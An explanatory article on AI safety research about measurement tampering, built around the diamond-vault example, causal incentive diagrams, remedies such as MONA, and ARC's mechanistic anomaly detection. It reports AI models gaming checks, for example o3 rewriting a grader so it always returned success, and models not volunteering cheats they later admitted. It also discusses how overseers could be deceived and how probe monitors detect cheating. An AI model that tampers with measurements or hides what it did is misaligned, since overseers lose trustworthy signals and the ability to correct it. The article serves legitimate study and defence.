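# Defining Tampering and Manipulation for AI Systems, and Detecting Measurement Tampering

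## Outcomes, measurements and overseers

Measurement tampering, a topic in AI safety research, is the corruption of the signals people use to judge an AI system, so that the signals show a good outcome that did not occur. It is closely related to manipulation, which is illegitimate influence on a person's beliefs, desires or choices, though there is much dispute about what makes influence illegitimate. Both problems start from the fact that developers usually cannot see the outcome of an AI's work, meaning what actually happened in the world. They can reward an AI for winning a board game, but in most other work they have to rely on measurements, which are recorded signals meant to show whether the outcome occurred. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives two everyday examples: running a function on a few test cases instead of checking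 that it always behaves, and timing visits to a website instead of finding out whether the visitors were satisfied.

### The diamond in the vault

Researchers in this area often return to a scenario from Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems safe. A building called the SmartVault holds a diamond. The building has so many sensors, locks and other moving parts that the owner does not know how to operate them all to stop a clever thief, so an AI operates them while the owner watches the room through a camera.

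To choose its actions, the AI uses a measurement predictor, which takes in the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People rate samples of this predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for an action sequence whose predicted footage would rate highly. People can follow some of these sequences step by step, but many are far too complicated, which is why the AI is needed. Some sequences end with the diamond gone and the camera still showing it, and these rate as highly as the ones that keep the diamond safe. The AI can choose one of them without any motive to harm the owner or take the diamond, because it is searching for footage that rates highly.

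The obvious fix is to add more cameras, including some that watch the others. Christiano and colleagues think this is worth doing but do not want to depend on it, because nobody can show in advance that it would hold up against a very capable system. They also dislike the prospect of an owner who keeps buying sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. Their view seems right, though each extra sensor makes a convincing fake take more work, and more work may leave more traces.

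### From the room to the overseer

Several steps lie between the diamond and the owner's belief that it is safe. A sensor picks up light from the room, and its signal goes into a record. Software turns the record into a reward, the number that training increases, and an overseer (the person or process that judges the AI from measurements) forms a belief about the room. The last two steps can come in either order. In the vault, the overseer's belief comes first because the reward depends on people's ratings, whereas an automated coding test produces a score that nobody may ever look at.

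Corruption can enter at any of these steps, including in the room itself. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the vault report, describes a robber who takes the diamond and puts a fake in its place between two frames of video. An engineer who inspected the camera would find nothing wrong with it, because it accurately records what is in front of the lens. The article also considers a replica that matches the diamond down to the position of each atom. ARC would still distinguish this replica from a diamond left alone, because the replica does not appear on camera for the normal reason.

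The record can be false even when the sensor works. Suppose the diamond is gone and the camera is pointing at the empty pedestal, but the file on the owner's disk is an hour of yesterday's footage on a loop.

An AI with access to the computer that stores the vault's scores could change a 0 to a 1 without faking any footage. Real systems have done similar things. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes a task based on programming-contest problems that METR gave to OpenAI's o3 model. The model replaced the function that evaluates solutions with one that always returned success, then submitted a trivial program and received a perfect accuracy score. On another task, it returned an object that counted as equal to whatever the grader compared it with. These were evaluations, so the scores did not feed back into o3's training.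 METR interprets the behaviour as a habit that earlier training had rewarded.

Finally, the overseer can be wrong even when the AI hasn't tampered with the room, the camera, the file or the score. The vault's AI could leave the camera alone and send the owner a message claiming that the pedestal is empty only because the diamond is out for cleaning. Roger and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write stories with more elaborate deceptions of this kind. In one, an AI with two months to earn five billion dollars forges the bank's website, writes a phishing email so that the auditor will accept the forgery, and invents transaction records to match.

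Christiano and colleagues give a similar list for the case they care about more, footage of people who look safe and happy. The data may not come from the camera, the camera may be facing a moving picture, the people may be actors, or tiny computers may control some of their neurons. In each case, they argue, the footage looks normal only because someone did additional work to make it look normal. For example, a moving picture in front of the camera could show anything, and it shows happy people because someone chose that.

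### Why training rewards corruption and success alike

Developers compute a reward *R*(*m*) from the measurements *m*. If guarding the diamond and looping the footage both put a diamond on screen, they produce the same *m* and therefore the same *R*(*m*), and training strengthens whichever behaviour came before the reward. Similarly, a coding agent can get a pass by fixing its code or by deleting the test that exposes the bug, as Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *HACKTRACE*.

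The reward may even favor looping the footage over guarding the diamond. Suppose guarding works nine times in ten, looping works 99 times in 100, and the reward is 1 whenever a diamond is on screen. The average reward is then 0.9 for guarding and 0.99 for looping, so training gradually shifts the AI toward looping.

Developers would reward the outcome directly if they could. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain why developers cannot. They call a fact latent when it is hidden from whoever is asking about it, and people cannot base feedback directly on a fact they do not observe. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can check an answer about temperature against the report. They cannot directly check an answer about sunshine, however good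 the AI's guess is, because nobody measured the sunshine. In the vault, developers likewise observe the footage but not the diamond itself.

### What the AI may know

Latent knowledge is information that a model represents internally but does not report. The vault's AI arguably has some, because it has to predict the footage that follows a complicated plan, even when the camera no longer shows the room. If it ignored the looped tape, it would wrongly predict an empty pedestal, so the tampering must affect its computation somewhere.

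The weak point is the word "know", for which Christiano and colleagues admit they have no formal definition. They offer informal signs of knowledge, including that the question concerns something concrete in the world, and that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact and is responsible for the model's good predictions. A predictor might still learn to associate types of plans with types of footage without working out where the diamond is, in which case there would be little knowledge to elicit. Whether real models do this is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models.

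A model that represents the fact can easily do so more accurately than its overseer. It may have more information, as Johann Galle did in 1846 when he observed Neptune through a telescope, while other astronomers had only calculated its position. It may also extract more from the same information. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams all its sensor data, from a camera and a laser scanner, to an operator who cannot read the laser data. The drone may represent what is in front of it much more accurately than the operator does.

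Current models sometimes reveal this sort of knowledge. After o3 produced a cheating plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably judged its hacks acceptable, so this awareness is inconsistent. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models admitted to all 55 of their cheats on impossible coding tasks when asked for a final report, although two of the three models, which accounted for 52 of the cheats, had not volunteered any of them. People could check those cases by reading the code, but the vault case is harder because the owner has no code to read.

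The natural approach is still to ask the vault's AI. Developers could add a question-answering part, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, and train it on easy cases where people are sure what happened. But two different reporters would pass this training. What Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator puts what the predictor has computed into human terms, while what they call the human simulator outputs what a person watching the footage would conclude. The two give identical answers on every training case and differ exactly when the footage would fool a person. If the people who label the training data make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies those mistakes.

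Friedl and colleagues turned this worry into a theorem. If the evaluator never errs during training but would err in some situation outside it, no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. Such training may well produce an honest agent anyway, and the theorem does not establish how likely that is. It also does not rule out methods that look inside the model.

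### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model is a stack of calculations arranged in layers. As it reads or writes each word or piece of a word (a token), every layer produces a long list of numbers, and these numbers are the model's activations. They carry whatever the model has worked out so far, in a form that people cannot read directly. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on them. It is usually linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

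score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

Here the *a*'s are activations, the *w*'s are weights and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the weights until examples with one label (say, "diamond present") tend to score high and those with the other label low. If the probe then works on examples outside its training set, the activations contain the information, though this does not prove that the model uses it.

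Probes appeal to people working on latent knowledge because they don't rely on the model's answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) found that linear probes usually recover a model's latent knowledge regardless of its output. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) used probes to score responses token by token and often detected signs of cheating near the start, although they had deliberately trained their models to cheat.

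Researchers mostly grade probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In this field, AUROC is usually the chance that a probe scores a random real positive higher than a random fake positive. All the measurements are good in both cases, but the outcome occurred only in the real positive. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A small case shows the arithmetic. On four nights the camera showed a diamond. On two of them the diamond was really there, and a probe gave those nights scores of 0.9 and 0.6. On the other two it was gone, and the scores were 0.7 and 0.2. That makes four pairs of one real night and one fake night:

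- 0.9 against 0.7: the real night scores higher.
- 0.9 against 0.2: the real night scores higher.
- 0.6 against 0.7: the fake night scores higher.
- 0.6 against 0.2: the real night scores higher.

The probe ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. A tie counts as half, so if the better fake had scored 0.6 instead of 0.7, the total would have been 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875.

AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it can be computed without a cut-off, but the owner of a vault needs one to decide which nights to trust. With the original scores, trusting every night above 0.5 accepts both nights when the diamond was safe and one of the thefts. Trusting only nights above 0.8 rejects every theft but raises a false alarm on one of the safe nights.

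Monitors can score very high when they have many labelled examples. Jiang and colleagues reached an average of 0.997 at telling shortcuts from honest attempts at the same programming problem. Their monitor combined activations with features of the finished files and was trained on more than 130,000 labelled attempts. In the vault, no one can label the most important cases, because in those cases everyone believes the misleading footage.

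### Two questions

An AI cannot guard a vault without affecting what people see and believe about it. It might clean the camera lens, move a lamp that throws glare on the pedestal, or truthfully tell the owner that the diamond is at the jeweller's. This raises the question of whether a rule can identify which influences on what the overseer sees and believes are illegitimate. The question matters in practice. On one of METR's coding tasks, models often wrote code to read an answer file that they wrongly assumed was there. METR counted this as reward hacking, but doubted whether trying to read answers that do not exist is really cheating.

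The other question is whether anyone can detect the illegitimate cases, with or without such a rule. Christiano and colleagues try to do without one, at least for now. They work on cases that nobody would dispute, such as a diamond that is no longer in the room, and set the borderline ones aside. This approach looks more promising for detecting tampering with cameras than for detecting manipulation of people. They concede in their report that the method would not catch subtle manipulation of the overseer, since the overseer may have no plain question to ask whose answer would reveal it.

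## Defining tampering by where an action enters the causal diagram

One way to distinguish guarding the diamond from looping the footage is by whether the AI changes the room or the record of the room. Several researchers have tried to make this distinction precise with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, chance events and rewards, with arrows showing what affects what. Tampering is then influence that reaches the reward through a part of the diagram the designer meant to keep off limits.

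### Paths from action to reward

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) sorts the nodes of a causal diagram into three kinds. A decision node is a choice the AI makes, a utility node is a quantity it tries to maximise, and structure nodes cover everything else that matters. An arrow from *X* to *Y* means that *X* can directly affect *Y*, unless *Y* is a decision node, in which case it means that the AI can observe *X* before it chooses.

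A simple diagram of the vault has two paths from the AI's action to its reward:

- action → diamond → reading → reward
- action → camera → reading → reward

The reading is whatever the owner's record shows. "Camera" covers everything that determines how that record depends on the room, including the lens, the direction the camera faces and the file on the disk.

An AI has an instrumental control incentive on a node if influencing that node is a means of getting more reward. The AI must be able to affect the node, and the node must affect the reward. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* why both conditions are needed. Under an older definition, the AI only had to benefit from control, so a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

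The formal definition uses a hypothetical. Take an AI that follows an optimal policy, and pick some other decision *d* that it could have made. Now set the node *X* to the value it would have had under *d*, and let everything else follow from what the AI really chose. Write *U* for the AI's total utility and *U*(*X* as under *d*) for its utility in this hypothetical. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy, some *d* gives

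E[*U*(*X* as under *d*)] ≠ E[*U*]

where E is the average given what the AI observes. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it has a path from the decision to *X* and on to a utility node. If there is no path, there is no incentive, whatever the probabilities are. If there is a path, an incentive is possible, but the numbers decide whether it exists.

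### The vault in numbers

Suppose a guarded diamond stays safe with probability 0.9 and an unguarded one with probability 0.5. The lens is dirty, so the reading matches the room with probability 0.8, whether the diamond is there or not. Cleaning the lens raises this to 0.95. A looped tape always shows a diamond. The AI gets a reward of 1 whenever the reading shows a diamond.

An AI that guards the diamond gets a good reading when the diamond is safe and the camera is right, or when the diamond is gone and the camera is wrong. With a dirty lens, the probability of a good reading is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. With a clean lens, it is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

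| Action | Chance the diamond is safe | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Guard, leave the lens dirty | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Guard and clean the lens | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| Loop the footage, don't guard | 0.5 | 1 |

A reward on the reading therefore favours looping, which is the worst of the three for the diamond.

Oddly, the definition gives the AI an instrumental control incentive on the camera but none on the diamond, even though the diagram has a path through the diamond. The optimal policy is to loop. If the AI still loops but the camera is in the state it would have been in under plain guarding, live and with a dirty lens, the average reward drops from 1 to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, because the unguarded diamond is there half the time. If the tape keeps running and the diamond is instead in the state it would have been in under guarding, the reward is still 1.

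If looping is impossible, the best choice is to guard and clean the lens. Putting the camera back in its dirty state would lower the reward from 0.86 to 0.74, so there is still an instrumental control incentive on the camera. Here it is an incentive to clean the lens, which most owners would welcome. Looping and cleaning both use the arrow from action to camera and both pass the same formal test, so the arrow alone cannot define tampering.

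### Tampering with the function and tampering with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) splits the reward process into a reward function, usually a computer program, and the information that goes into it. An AI can tamper with either.

Their example of tampering with the reward function is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, though the designer wants only diamonds. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, set the rewards for rocks and diamonds. They start out wrong, so the agent is rewarded for rocks. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. But each number also has its own square, and stepping on it flips the number. An agent that maximises the reward it receives sets both numbers to +1 and then collects everything. o3 did something similar when it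 replaced the function that evaluated its solutions.

In the other version of the grid, the reward function receives a view of only four squares near the agent, and the agent can place fake diamonds over that view. It covers all four squares with fakes, walks to the goal area and gets the maximum reward. This is tampering with the inputs, as is looping the vault's footage.

Both definitions rely on more than the arrows in the causal diagram. An agent tampers with the reward function if it breaks one of the conditions under which the user expected the function to be correct, such as the condition that the agent does not walk around the user. It tampers with the inputs if it changes the relation between the observations and the features that matter for the task "beyond its intended range of variation". Some variation is acceptable. For example, a robot that shares a camera with its reward function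 changes this relation every time it turns its head.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also separate tampering from gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly chosen reward without interfering with the process that computes it. For example, an AI playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners went in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the course. It exploited a score that measured racing poorly, without changing how the game computed it.

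### Changing what the AI optimises

The diagrams are perhaps more useful for finding remedies than for defining the problem. If an incentive needs a path, a designer can look for an objective that breaks the path. The remedy for tampering with the reward function is to have the agent judge future states by its current reward function. At time *k* it maximises the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ) instead of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ), where *S*ₜ is the state at a later time *t* and Θ stands for the settings of the reward function. The agent then gains nothing under its current reward function by changing a 0 to a 1 later.

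This has a side effect. An agent that foresees how an update would change its later behaviour has a reason to prevent the update, so in the grid it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show that the problem goes away if the agent plans as though it would keep its current reward function forever. It then collects diamonds without avoiding the user or touching the squares that flip the numbers. They assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, which could easily be false. For example, if other people can read the function, the agent might gain by rewriting it to look cooperative.

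An alternative is to use the reward function the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy. The agent then cannot gain by steering the user, but it may gain by finding out sooner what the user would have said. The paper mentions forceful interrogation as one way to do this.

None of this stops the vault's AI from looping the footage, because the current reward function gives looped footage the maximum reward. One remedy for input tampering is a reward that depends on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. In the grid, the reward could be given only for moving one step up, one step right and then stopping. Such a reward always exists if some policy reliably does the task, but it is nearly useless, since anyone who could write it could program the moves directly.

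A better idea, which the paper takes from Bill Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's own belief about the world. To see why this might work, suppose the AI in the vault example gets its reward only when it is at least 98% sure that the diamond is safe. After a good reading through a dirty lens, its confidence should be 0.72 / 0.74, or about 97%, which is not enough. After a good reading through a clean lens, it should be 0.855 / 0.86, or about 99%. An AI that looped the footage learns nothing from the tape and stays at 50%. The average rewards are therefore 0 for guarding behind a dirty lens, 0.86 for guarding and cleaning, and 0 for looping. This gives the AI a reason to clean the lens but not to loop the footage, without the designer having to say which changes to the camera are acceptable.

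This remedy requires the reward function to decode the AI's beliefs correctly. If the function decodes some internal states incorrectly, the AI can earn reward by entering those states. This is again the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, so the remedy works only as well as people's methods for reading a model's internals.

### Cutting an arrow

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers a more general remedy that covers several of the earlier ones as special cases. The designer marks as delicate any part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, which might include a person's political beliefs. When the agent evaluates an action, it calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed the way it would under some default action. The action's effects along causal paths through the delicate part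 therefore don't change the calculated reward.

In a toy example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent calculates as if the person were still on the path, so it expects no gain from pushing them and takes the long way. It still takes the short way if the person ends up in the river by accident.

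In the vault, the designer could mark the camera as delicate and take the live camera with its dirty lens as the default. Guarding then scores 0.74, and looping scores only 0.5, because the score is calculated from what the dirty camera would show of the unguarded room. The AI guards the diamond, as the owner wanted. But guarding the diamond and cleaning the lens also scores 0.74, so the AI has lost its reason to clean the lens as well as its reason to loop the tape. If cleaning takes any effort, the AI won't do it.

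Removing an agent's incentive to influence something also does not remove the influence. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommendation system whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. They marked the users' preferences as delicate. Preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still drifted somewhat, as they did even when the system recommended articles at random. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman had raised this problem in *Counterfactual control incentives*, and researchers behind the incentive concept agreed that such influence can occur as a side effect. The method is therefore safe only where these side effects do little harm. That seems plausible for a reward program on a separate computer, but less so for people's reading preferences.

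Someone also has to choose what is delicate and what counts as the default. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which treats incentives as one of four ingredients of manipulation, points out that these choices can hide value judgements. If the default for a news recommender is "no recommender", it matters whether that means a random feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all.

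### Shorter horizons

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) change how far ahead an AI optimises. They train an agent so that each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. They use the path criterion to prove that this agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them.

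One of their tests resembles the vault example. An agent on a grid gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. With ordinary training over a long horizon, the agent learns to push one box in front of the camera and then put both boxes into the hole. With MONA, it puts in one box and leaves the camera alone. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed this contrast using released data from a neural-network version of the test, in which the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did.

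That version relied on an overseer with perfect foresight. When Heath replaced it with a learned model, the best agent still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, down from 99.9%. It was trained for only about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million for the original, so the result is weak evidence about how well learned overseers would eventually do.

MONA blocks plans in which one step sets up a later one, but it doesn't prevent cheating in a single step. If the vault's AI needs an hour of preparation to loop the footage, MONA removes its incentive to start. The AI still has an incentive to swap the file if it can do so with one command and the overseer rates the resulting picture highly. According to the proof, the agent also still has an incentive to sway the overseer who approves its current action.

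MONA does not settle where the boundary lies, because its diagrams, like the earlier ones, take the world's causal structure as given. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls such analysis descriptive for that reason. The framework is still being built on, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering, deception and manipulation among the safety problems to which researchers have applied it.

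### Attempts to repair the definition

Looping the camera's footage and cleaning its lens enter the causal diagram at the same arrow, so the arrow alone can't define tampering. The broadest definition would count all influence on the camera as tampering. That would rule out looping, but also cleaning the lens, fixing a loose cable and, for a robot with the camera on its head, looking around. Applying the same rule to influence on people's beliefs would be worse. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses maths exercises for students. Its purpose is to change what students believe about maths, so the rule would make it useless.

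A ban on all influence also misses some tampering. Suppose the AI puts a replica on the pedestal and leaves the camera alone. If the "diamond" node in the diagram stands for whatever is on the pedestal, the rule permits the swap, because the AI has acted only on the room. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues avoid this problem by relating the camera's reading to the features that matter for the task. The "diamond" node then stands for the original stone, and anything that makes the camera show a diamond when the stone is gone belongs to the "camera" node. Their solution is sensible, but it means the same physical act can enter the diagram at either node, depending on how the designer defined them.

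Forbidding only changes that make the camera less accurate seems more promising, but it would still allow some tampering. The rule would let the AI clean the lens, which raises accuracy from 0.8 to 0.95, and would stop it from looping the tape in an unguarded vault, where the picture would be right only half the time. But if the AI loops the tape and also guards the diamond, the tape always shows a diamond and the diamond is there nine times in ten, so the picture is right with probability 0.9. The rule would allow this because the dirty camera was right with probability only 0.8.

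The designer could fix this by measuring accuracy separately for nights when the diamond is there and nights when it is gone, and requiring that neither figure fall. This rule excludes the tape, which is never right when the diamond is gone. But the AI could still clean the lens only on nights when it knows the diamond is safe. Accuracy would rise to 0.95 on those nights and stay at 0.8 on the others, so the AI would break no rule. Its chance of a good reading would be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875, slightly more than the 0.86 it would get by cleaning every night. The AI therefore does best by leaving the lens dirty when the diamond is gone, which is when the owner most needs a clear picture. People would disagree about whether this is tampering or bad maintenance.

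The accuracy rule also forbids too much. Some real vaults fill with thick fog when a burglar breaks in. The rule would forbid the fog because it makes the camera useless for several minutes, even though it may save the diamond.

The remaining option is to define tampering by the designer's intentions. The designer can say that fog during a break-in is fine, that selective cleaning is not, and that nobody may touch the file on the disk. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues in effect do this when they refer to intended conditions and an intended range, and it handles every case the designer thought about. For other cases, if everything the designer did not intend is tampering, an AI that discovers and repairs a cracked cable has tampered. Counting only what the designer ruled out would allow tricks that nobody foresaw, which are the most worrying. A dishonest designer might also intend the looped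 tape, perhaps to fool an insurer, and the AI would then not be tampering under this definition.

The AI's intentions do not help much in defining tampering either. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns what optimal policies would gain from control. An AI that cleans the lens to get better readings acts for the same reason as one that loops the tape to get them.

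In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong tries to define wireheading, an older term for much the same thing as tampering, without a fixed causal diagram. He says an AI wireheads if, instead of pursuing a goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that was meant to measure the goal, so that the channel no longer measures it. For example, an AI tasked with raising air pressure is wireheading if it builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. If it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, it has done something terrible, but it has not merely manipulated a measurement. If the domes grow until they merge into one around the planet, wireheading gradually turns into something else, with no particular size marking the change.

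One commenter replied that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes, so the doubtful cases might rarely come up. That may be right, and a definition can be useful even if some cases are unclear. But Armstrong accepts that his definition depends on what people wanted. If two AIs are competing for a high score and nobody cares how they get it, seizing control of the scoreboard is a good strategy and doesn't count as tampering.

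Everitt, Hutter and colleagues make the same concession about their grid. They write that the standard description of such a problem, which lists the states, actions and rewards, is not enough to identify tampering with the reward function. A square that flips a number is part of the reward function only because the designers say so. In a coding task, developers can easily list the test files and forbid the AI to edit them. The list for the vault's camera is longer and has gaps, and it is hard to see how anyone would begin to write one for the owner's beliefs.

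## Defining tampering by why the measurement came out as it did

In 2022 Paul Christiano, working with Mark Xu at ARC, proposed a definition of tampering that doesn't require a designer to list every way of corrupting a camera. The designer collects cases in which nobody corrupted the camera, finds out why the diamond appears on screen in those cases, and checks whether it appears for the same reason in a new one. If it appears for a different reason, the new case is suspect. As ARC explains in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the proposal relies only on tampering being a different mechanism from the normal one. Whether anyone can always tell two mechanisms apart is a separate problem.

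### The normal reason

The explanation is about the footage that the measurement predictor forecasts for a plan, so the owner can reject a bad plan before the AI acts on it.

ARC wants to use the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its inputs to explain why the predictor forecasts a diamond. It isn't enough to say that developers trained the predictor to match reality, because that is equally true when it correctly forecasts looped footage. ARC's explanation, which it calls π, would trace how this particular computation produces pictures of a diamond that stays put from frame to frame and looks consistent from every angle.

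In the abstract version, a function *f* takes in a situation *x* and returns a number, such as 1 if the model forecasts a diamond on camera and 0 if it does not. *D* is a trusted set, meaning a set of cases in which the measurements match the outcome, and E[*f*] is the average of *f* over *D*. Given a new case *x*\*, the question is how much of

*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

comes from the reasons that make *f* vary within *D*.

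Suppose the model forecasts a diamond in 80% of the trusted cases and an empty pedestal in the other 20%, where a thief really has taken the diamond. Then E[*f*] = 0.8. In a new case the model forecasts a diamond, so the difference from the average is 1 − 0.8 = +0.2. If the diamond is in the room, π also gives +0.2, which accounts for the whole difference. If the diamond is gone and a tape is looping, π gives 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, because under π an empty pedestal should look empty. π then accounts for none of the +0.2, so something else must be producing the picture.

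ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. An ordinary anomaly detector looks for unusual inputs, whereas this one looks for inputs that the model processes in an unusual way. A new carpet in the vault is an unusual input, but the predictor may still predict the picture of the diamond for the usual reason, which is that the diamond is there.

Which cases count as abnormal depends on the details of π. Suppose that, according to π, diamonds look stable because cameras record light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber corrupts the camera, it no longer records that light. If the robber leaves a fake, the arrangement of atoms changes between frames, and the picture stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. An atomically perfect replica is harder to classify as abnormal, since the arrangement is the same before and after. For this case, ARC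 uses another step in π, which is that the atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them. Swapping the stone is an enormous disturbance, and it leaves the arrangement unchanged only because someone engineered it that way.

This approach does better than the causal diagram on several of the earlier cases. It distinguishes looping the tape from cleaning the lens, because the diamond still produces the picture when the lens is clean. It also catches an AI that loops the tape while guarding the diamond, because the picture comes from the tape even when the diamond is safe. Fog during a break-in is not a problem for the definition, because the camera then shows no diamond and there is no reassuring picture to explain. However, the definition still misses the AI that cleans the lens only when the diamond is safe, because it applies to one picture at a time and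 each of that AI's clear pictures has a normal cause.

### Gliders

ARC works through a much simpler example in *Finding gliders in the game of life*. The Game of Life is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes step by step under fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells. In empty space, the same pattern reappears after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

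Some scientists who do not know the rules watch two cells through sensors A and B, which fire when their cell is alive. B is 25 cells from A along a diagonal, so a glider that crosses A reaches B 25 × 4 = 100 steps later. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the two were independent, A would fire and B would follow 100 steps later on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps. The scientists see this pattern on 0.01% of steps, which is 100 times as often and means that B fires 100 steps after 10% of A's firings.

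The scientists train a model to reproduce the readings. ARC supposes that the model fills a large grid at random with 10% of cells alive, runs the rules for 1,000 steps and reports the states of cells A and B. The scientists then try to explain why the pattern is so common in the model's output. Their first attempt treats all cells as independent, which puts the share of live cells at 5% after one step and about 0.75% after two. It cannot explain the pattern because it predicts no connection between A and B.

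A better argument also accounts for gliders. The starting grid contains one with probability of about 0.004% per cell. This figure can be roughly reproduced by noting that five particular cells are all alive with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and that a glider passes through four shapes as it moves. The cells ahead of the glider are probably empty, so the rules carry it through A and on to B. The argument therefore gives a rate of about 0.004%, which is 40 times the rate from coincidence and two-fifths of the actual rate. ARC admits that the argument is crude, partly because it leaves out gliders that form later.

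The scientists can also use the argument to test new cases, by checking inside the model whether a glider appeared and whether nothing got in its way. Suppose one glider crosses A and then hits debris, while another glider arrives at B from elsewhere at exactly the right moment. The sensors give the same readings as for a single glider, but the argument does not apply, because nothing travelled from A to B. ARC would also reject a case where the crash creates a new glider that heads for B.

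The scientists never had to define a glider. They noticed a correlation, and "glider" can mean whatever in the model produces it. Xu described a version of this for the vault when Daniel Filan interviewed him in 2023. A camera and a scale each register a diamond half the time. If they were independent, both would do so 25% of the time, but both do so 50% of the time because the same diamond sets them both off. For two readings *X* and *Y* that are each 0 or 1,

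E[*XY*] = E[*X*]E[*Y*] + Cov(*X*, *Y*)

which here is 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25. The covariance, Cov(*X*, *Y*), is the part that independence fails to predict, so it is the part that needs an explanation. For the gliders, it is 0.01% − 0.0001% = 0.0099%.

### Leaving out rare reasons

A complete explanation of why diamonds appear on camera might include tampering, since even a carefully chosen trusted set could contain a little of it, or the model could assign it a small probability. ARC proposes testing parts of the explanation instead. The designer picks a small ε larger than the share of cases with bad causes. Any part of the explanation that covers at least 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour is "plausibly good". The detector flags a new case if at least one plausibly good part fails to account for it.

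For example, suppose the diamond appears on camera for one of three reasons: nobody tried to steal it (90% of appearances), a guard stopped a thief (9.99%), or someone secretly corrupted the camera (0.01%). An explanation that omits the corruption still covers 99.99% of appearances, which is enough if ε is 0.1%. That explanation cannot account for a looped tape, so the detector flags the tape. An explanation that omits the guard covers only 90.01%, so any sufficient explanation must include him, and a night when he stops a thief is not flagged. The designer does not need to know which reason is the bad one.

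The method fails if the reasons are divided too finely. ARC imagines a billion equally common types of object permanence and an ε of one in a billion. The detector could then leave out any single type, and would flag an ordinary night that depended on it. ARC considers this manageable because the designer could make ε smaller.

Arbitrary divisions of an argument cause a worse problem. Any new night has some rare feature, such as a particular pattern of dust on the floor. Suppose we split the normal explanation into "the diamond stays put and the dust has this pattern" and "the diamond stays put and the dust does not". Dropping the rare half barely weakens the explanation of the trusted set, but the remaining half does not cover the new night, so the detector would flag everything. ARC hopes to allow only divisions already present in the original argument, which presumably never mentions dust.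 That is plausible, but it depends on what form explanations take.

### A diamond that is safe for a new reason

The most serious objection is that a good plan can also look like tampering. If no one tried to rob the vault in any trusted case, an AI that builds a wall to stop a robber has kept the diamond on camera in a new way. ARC concedes that the basic method could flag the wall as strongly as it flags tampering. Vaniver, commenting on ARC's article, argued that important cases are typically like this. For example, a new drug that cures a cancer cannot cure it for the normal reason, because nobody has cured it before.

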